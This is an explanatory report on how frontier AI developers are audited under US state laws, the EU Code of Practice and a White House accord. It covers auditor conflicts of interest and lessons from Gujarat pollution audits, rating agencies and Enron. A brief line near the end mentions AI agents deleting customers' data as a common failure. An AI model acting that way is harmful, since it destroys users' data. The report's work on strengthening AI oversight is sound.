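The table shows the position in early December 2026. In all three states, a *large frontier developer* is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

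| Law or commitment | Applies to | Outside audit or evaluation | Who chooses and pays | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | The developer | 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required; developers disclose any outside involvement | Not addressed | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None required; developers disclose any outside involvement | Not addressed | In force since January 2026 |
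| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | None required; the state approves and registers auditors | The company may pay, at market rates | Criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and provide the most powerful general-purpose models | External evaluation, with two exemptions | The company finds the evaluator | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies | An outside auditor, as a voluntary pledge | The company | By 31 December 2026 |

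#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act's text, however, limits the audit to one section, which requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework, publish a report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the company's framework also promised to report it.

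The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could also earn consulting fees from the developer. The law sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor or how quickly it can replace one.

Auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law. The company can make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It also decides what to redact from the published audit report, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. State officials receive the redacted version, and the company may still redact the report if they ask for it, so they may be unable to check whether it had a good reason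 to remove a damaging passage.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

#### New York and California

New York was nearly the first to require an annual independent audit. The RAISE Act that its governor signed in December 2025 included this requirement, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March removed it. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The developer could apparently comply by stating that there were none. California's SB 53 does not require an audit either.

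The two laws that California's governor signed in September regulate auditors instead of developers. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

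From January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered people from offering or carrying out the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It will also let the public report misconduct by registered auditors.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show how they will meet those duties. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose *systemic risk*, but not the AI systems built on them. Under the code, an outside evaluator could therefore test the model inside a firm's coding agent without anyone testing the agent.

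The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the conditions. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risk unless:

- the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or
- the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

The evaluators should get adequate access, which could include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Most outside testers had less access than this when the Commission published the code. But the second exemption could weaken the rule considerably, because qualified evaluators are scarce and several developers may want them at the same time.

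#### The federal government

President Trump called the one-page White House accord "morally binding", according to CNBC. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know which controls the standards will require.

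Three major federal bills on frontier AI were pending in early December, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. But the White House had urged Congress in March to override state AI laws, and an override could end the Illinois requirement before the first audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits.

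### Why it matters who chooses

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if the fee is fixed. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a developer and could keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract, it costs the firm an expected $480,000 (0.4 × 4 × $300,000). If a lenient report has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that costs the firm $2 million, its expected cost is $100,000. Honesty becomes more profitable if the chance of a scandal rises above 24%, or if the developer can no longer replace the auditor.

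The Illinois rule on fees stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't change this calculation, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

When a company chooses its own auditor, the results can be biased even if every auditor is honest, because some are stricter than others. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 50% chance of judging the company's controls adequate. If the company can ask all five for their initial views before it signs a contract, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be inclined to approve.

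*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes conflicts of interest other than the fee. Many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still hold shares in them. Others may hope to work at the company they are assessing. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the digest, the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit.

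### The experiment in Gujarat

There is unusually good evidence on what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants likely to cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

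- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to re-measure a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

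Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the same period and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

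#### How far this carries over to AI

The finding about the old rules should carry over fairly well to AI audits, because it resulted from auditors wanting to keep their clients, and an AI auditor hired under the Illinois law will have the same motive. The scale of the problem could be quite different, because AI audits will attract more public attention than audits of a medium-sized factory's chimneys.

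The new rules would be harder to copy in AI audits. A second technician can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. Someone could similarly re-check whether a developer's filters were on or whether its monitor covered every agent. But nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model has hidden goals, so if a second auditor disagreed with the first, the second might be wrong.

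Re-checking only a sample of an auditor's factual claims can deter dishonesty. If a regulator re-checks one claim in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five claims has a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

Random assignment also works better in a large market. If only three AI auditors are qualified and one has a research contract with the developer, the regulator would have to choose between the other two, and the developer could build relationships with both.

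The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central payment pool could get much weaker results. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, since the regulator could punish serious polluters. An honest AI audit may change little if the company can afford the penalty and its customers don't read the report.

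### How audits have failed elsewhere

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came much later and never threatened their survival. An agency that had refused to give the top rating would have lost business immediately.

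The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a different conflict of interest. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud. The damage to Andersen's reputation did drive its clients away, but only after Enron had collapsed and thousands of people had lost their jobs and pensions.

Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few are left. AI regulators could easily face the same problem. If only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, revoking one organisation's licence might leave some developers without an auditor.

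An audit law can also fail because companies don't obey it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for bias and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires.

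The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit ignored the law or didn't need one. Even the city found only one violation where a state review in December 2025 identified 17, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company.

Illinois should have less trouble identifying which companies its law covers. Revenue and computing power are easier to define than influence on a hiring decision, few companies meet both thresholds, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. People will probably notice if a company on the list publishes no audit, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of a published one.

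### Should governments license private verifiers?

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments set the safety results they want and license private organisations to make sure companies achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar plan since June 2025. Scholl describes Fathom's version as voluntary for developers, who get some protection from lawsuits if they take part. A licensed organisation that fails to deliver the required results can lose its licence.

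Supporters expect competing verifiers to develop better tests than a government would, which is a serious argument in AI because evaluation methods go out of date so quickly. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that government oversight is needed because verifiers could otherwise come to depend on the large AI companies and start "rubber-stamping stuff". He and Scholl agree about this danger but disagree about whether a licence is enough to prevent it.

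Scholl thinks developers will choose the fastest and cheapest licensed verifier, and that every verifier will then do the minimum the government allows. AI customers may not object, because some might see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features, whereas people buying a building usually want it to meet strict fire rules. Much of the harm from an AI disaster may fall on people who never bought the system.

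The evidence from other industries supports Scholl on the main point. The rating agencies were certified and the state had approved Gujarat's auditors, but both still gave clients the results they wanted. A licence can keep out unqualified people, but it doesn't change who pays the qualified ones.

But the Gujarat experiment also shows that private auditors can report honestly when their clients don't choose them and someone checks their work. This counts against the broader claim that private auditors will always favour the people they audit. Scholl replies that random assignment would remove the competition for clients that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

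Auditors could compete on accuracy instead. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors earned more for accurate readings, and a regulator could similarly give more assignments to the auditors of AI systems who catch the most problems. To measure this, the regulator would need to know about some problems in advance. For example, it could ask a developer to switch off monitoring for a few test agents and see which auditors notice. But rewarding auditors for finding planted problems might lead them to neglect problems that are harder to plant.

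Protection from lawsuits also matters, because the more protection a certificate gives, the more a company gains from finding a lenient verifier. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final law's weaker rule, an audit is relevant but not conclusive, so companies have less reason to look for a lenient verifier and less reason to hire a verifier at all.

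California has adopted the licence without the features that worked in Gujarat. Companies can choose their own IVO and pay it directly, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of its work. Much will depend on the criteria, which the state still has to write. The state must consider whether an IVO can keep its financial relationships from affecting its judgement, so it could refuse to approve one that earns most of its income from a single developer.

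The political backing for these measures is also a reason for some caution. The state senate's analysis, *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), lists Fathom as the source of the bill, and Fathom also helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act, which includes similar verifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both California laws. Their support suggests that neither company expects the laws to be very burdensome, though it doesn't prove that the laws are weak, since companies can benefit from clear rules.

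### The evaluators' money

METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money to spend than it did. It plans to use the new funding for risk assessments, investigations of incidents and tests of companies' monitoring, among other work.

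METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. It has generally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. These can be valuable, since the AI analysis alone in the OpenAI investigation would have cost about $400,000 at list prices.

Other evaluators have different sources of income. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, announced $40 million in new funding in August and has grown from 8 employees to about 30 this year. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, citing the "importance and urgency" of the task. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

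These organisations are small compared with the companies they examine. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. According to CNA, Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest $2 billion in model evaluation, about 28 times METR's new commitments. If most of the money comes from developers, the best-funded evaluators may also be the least independent.

Small evaluators also have to protect the secrets developers share with them, so they must spend some of their budget on security before they can spend any on testing. Earlier this year, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

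Donations also have drawbacks, because donors can lose interest, change their priorities or own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to examine its internal models. METR had no legal right to see the internal models and information that four companies shared for its Frontier Risk Report. If one of the companies had said no, METR could not have obtained the same access elsewhere.

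Control over access gives the developer much the same influence as a paying client. The developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, offer a shorter visit or give better access to a friendlier group. An evaluator that expects this may soften a criticism without anyone asking it to. METR acknowledged leaving some unflattering claims out of its four-company report partly for this reason.

Depending on a developer for access may be worse in one respect than depending on it for fees. An auditor that loses a client can look for another, but only OpenAI can give an evaluator access to OpenAI's unreleased models. A group that specialises in evaluations requiring deep access to frontier systems has perhaps half a dozen US developers it could work with.

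An Illinois law will partly solve the problem of access by entitling auditors hired by a developer to the materials they need. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the law gives no access to researchers the developer hasn't hired.

The firm buying the coding agent should therefore ask about more than the fee. It can ask:

- who chose the auditor, and from how many candidates
- what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer, including consulting work
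- whether the auditor gets free models or computing time
- whether the developer changed auditors recently, and why

The most worrying case would be a company changing auditors without explanation after a critical report, because other auditors will fear losing clients for honest work.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a common fund | No auditor depends on one company's fee | Control of the fund; access |
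| A regulator assigns auditors | Companies can't shop for a lenient one | Too few auditors; the regulator's own competence |
| Insurers require audits | Someone who pays for accidents wants accurate information | Losses too large or unfamiliar to insure |
| Public bodies do the work | No fee from the company | Political pressure, hiring, and access that may still be voluntary |
| Legal protection for researchers and employees | More people can find and report problems | No right to see internal systems |

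Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million, so the fund could support several organisations the size of METR. An independent nonprofit would run it, and assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period.

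The proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers created, to start the fund. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report, and the fund would have the same problem as a single auditor. A compulsory fee would be safer. From January 2027, Illinois and New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The states could collect money for the fund the same way, but they would need new legislation to spend it on auditors.

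Having a regulator assign auditors is the most direct way to keep developers from shopping for a lenient one, and it could be combined with a common fund. The regulator could let a developer object to an auditor on specific grounds, such as a security problem or ties to a competitor. It should publish how often each developer objects, because a developer could use repeated objections to choose its auditor. Rotating auditors would also help, though it can remove an auditor who has just learned how a company's systems work and is often the most likely to notice a change in them.

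Insurers that have to pay for accidents have a strong reason to want accurate audits, and they can offer lower premiums to companies that pass a demanding one. This has worked for ordinary risks such as steam boilers, where accidents were common enough to study and each one did limited damage. A catastrophe caused by AI could affect many policyholders at once, and insurers have little experience to base a price on. Insurance will therefore probably do more for audits of common failures, such as agents that delete customers' data, than for audits of catastrophic risk. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurance needs clear liability laws, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

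Government bodies such as AISI and CAISI don't need fees from developers, and a law could give them a right of access that no private evaluator has. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome critical findings. These bodies may be more useful re-checking private audits than doing every audit themselves. Re-checking takes fewer people, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that re-checking some audits can also improve the others.

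The last remedy is to protect researchers whom nobody has appointed as auditors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. This would help outsiders, including groups that no company would choose as its auditor, test released products. It wouldn't reveal what happens inside the company, which often only employees can report.

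The Illinois law protects staff who work on serious safety incidents when they disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to the auditor. An employee who tells the auditor that the company has hidden something would have to rely on another law for protection, even though the auditor may be the first outsider to ask.
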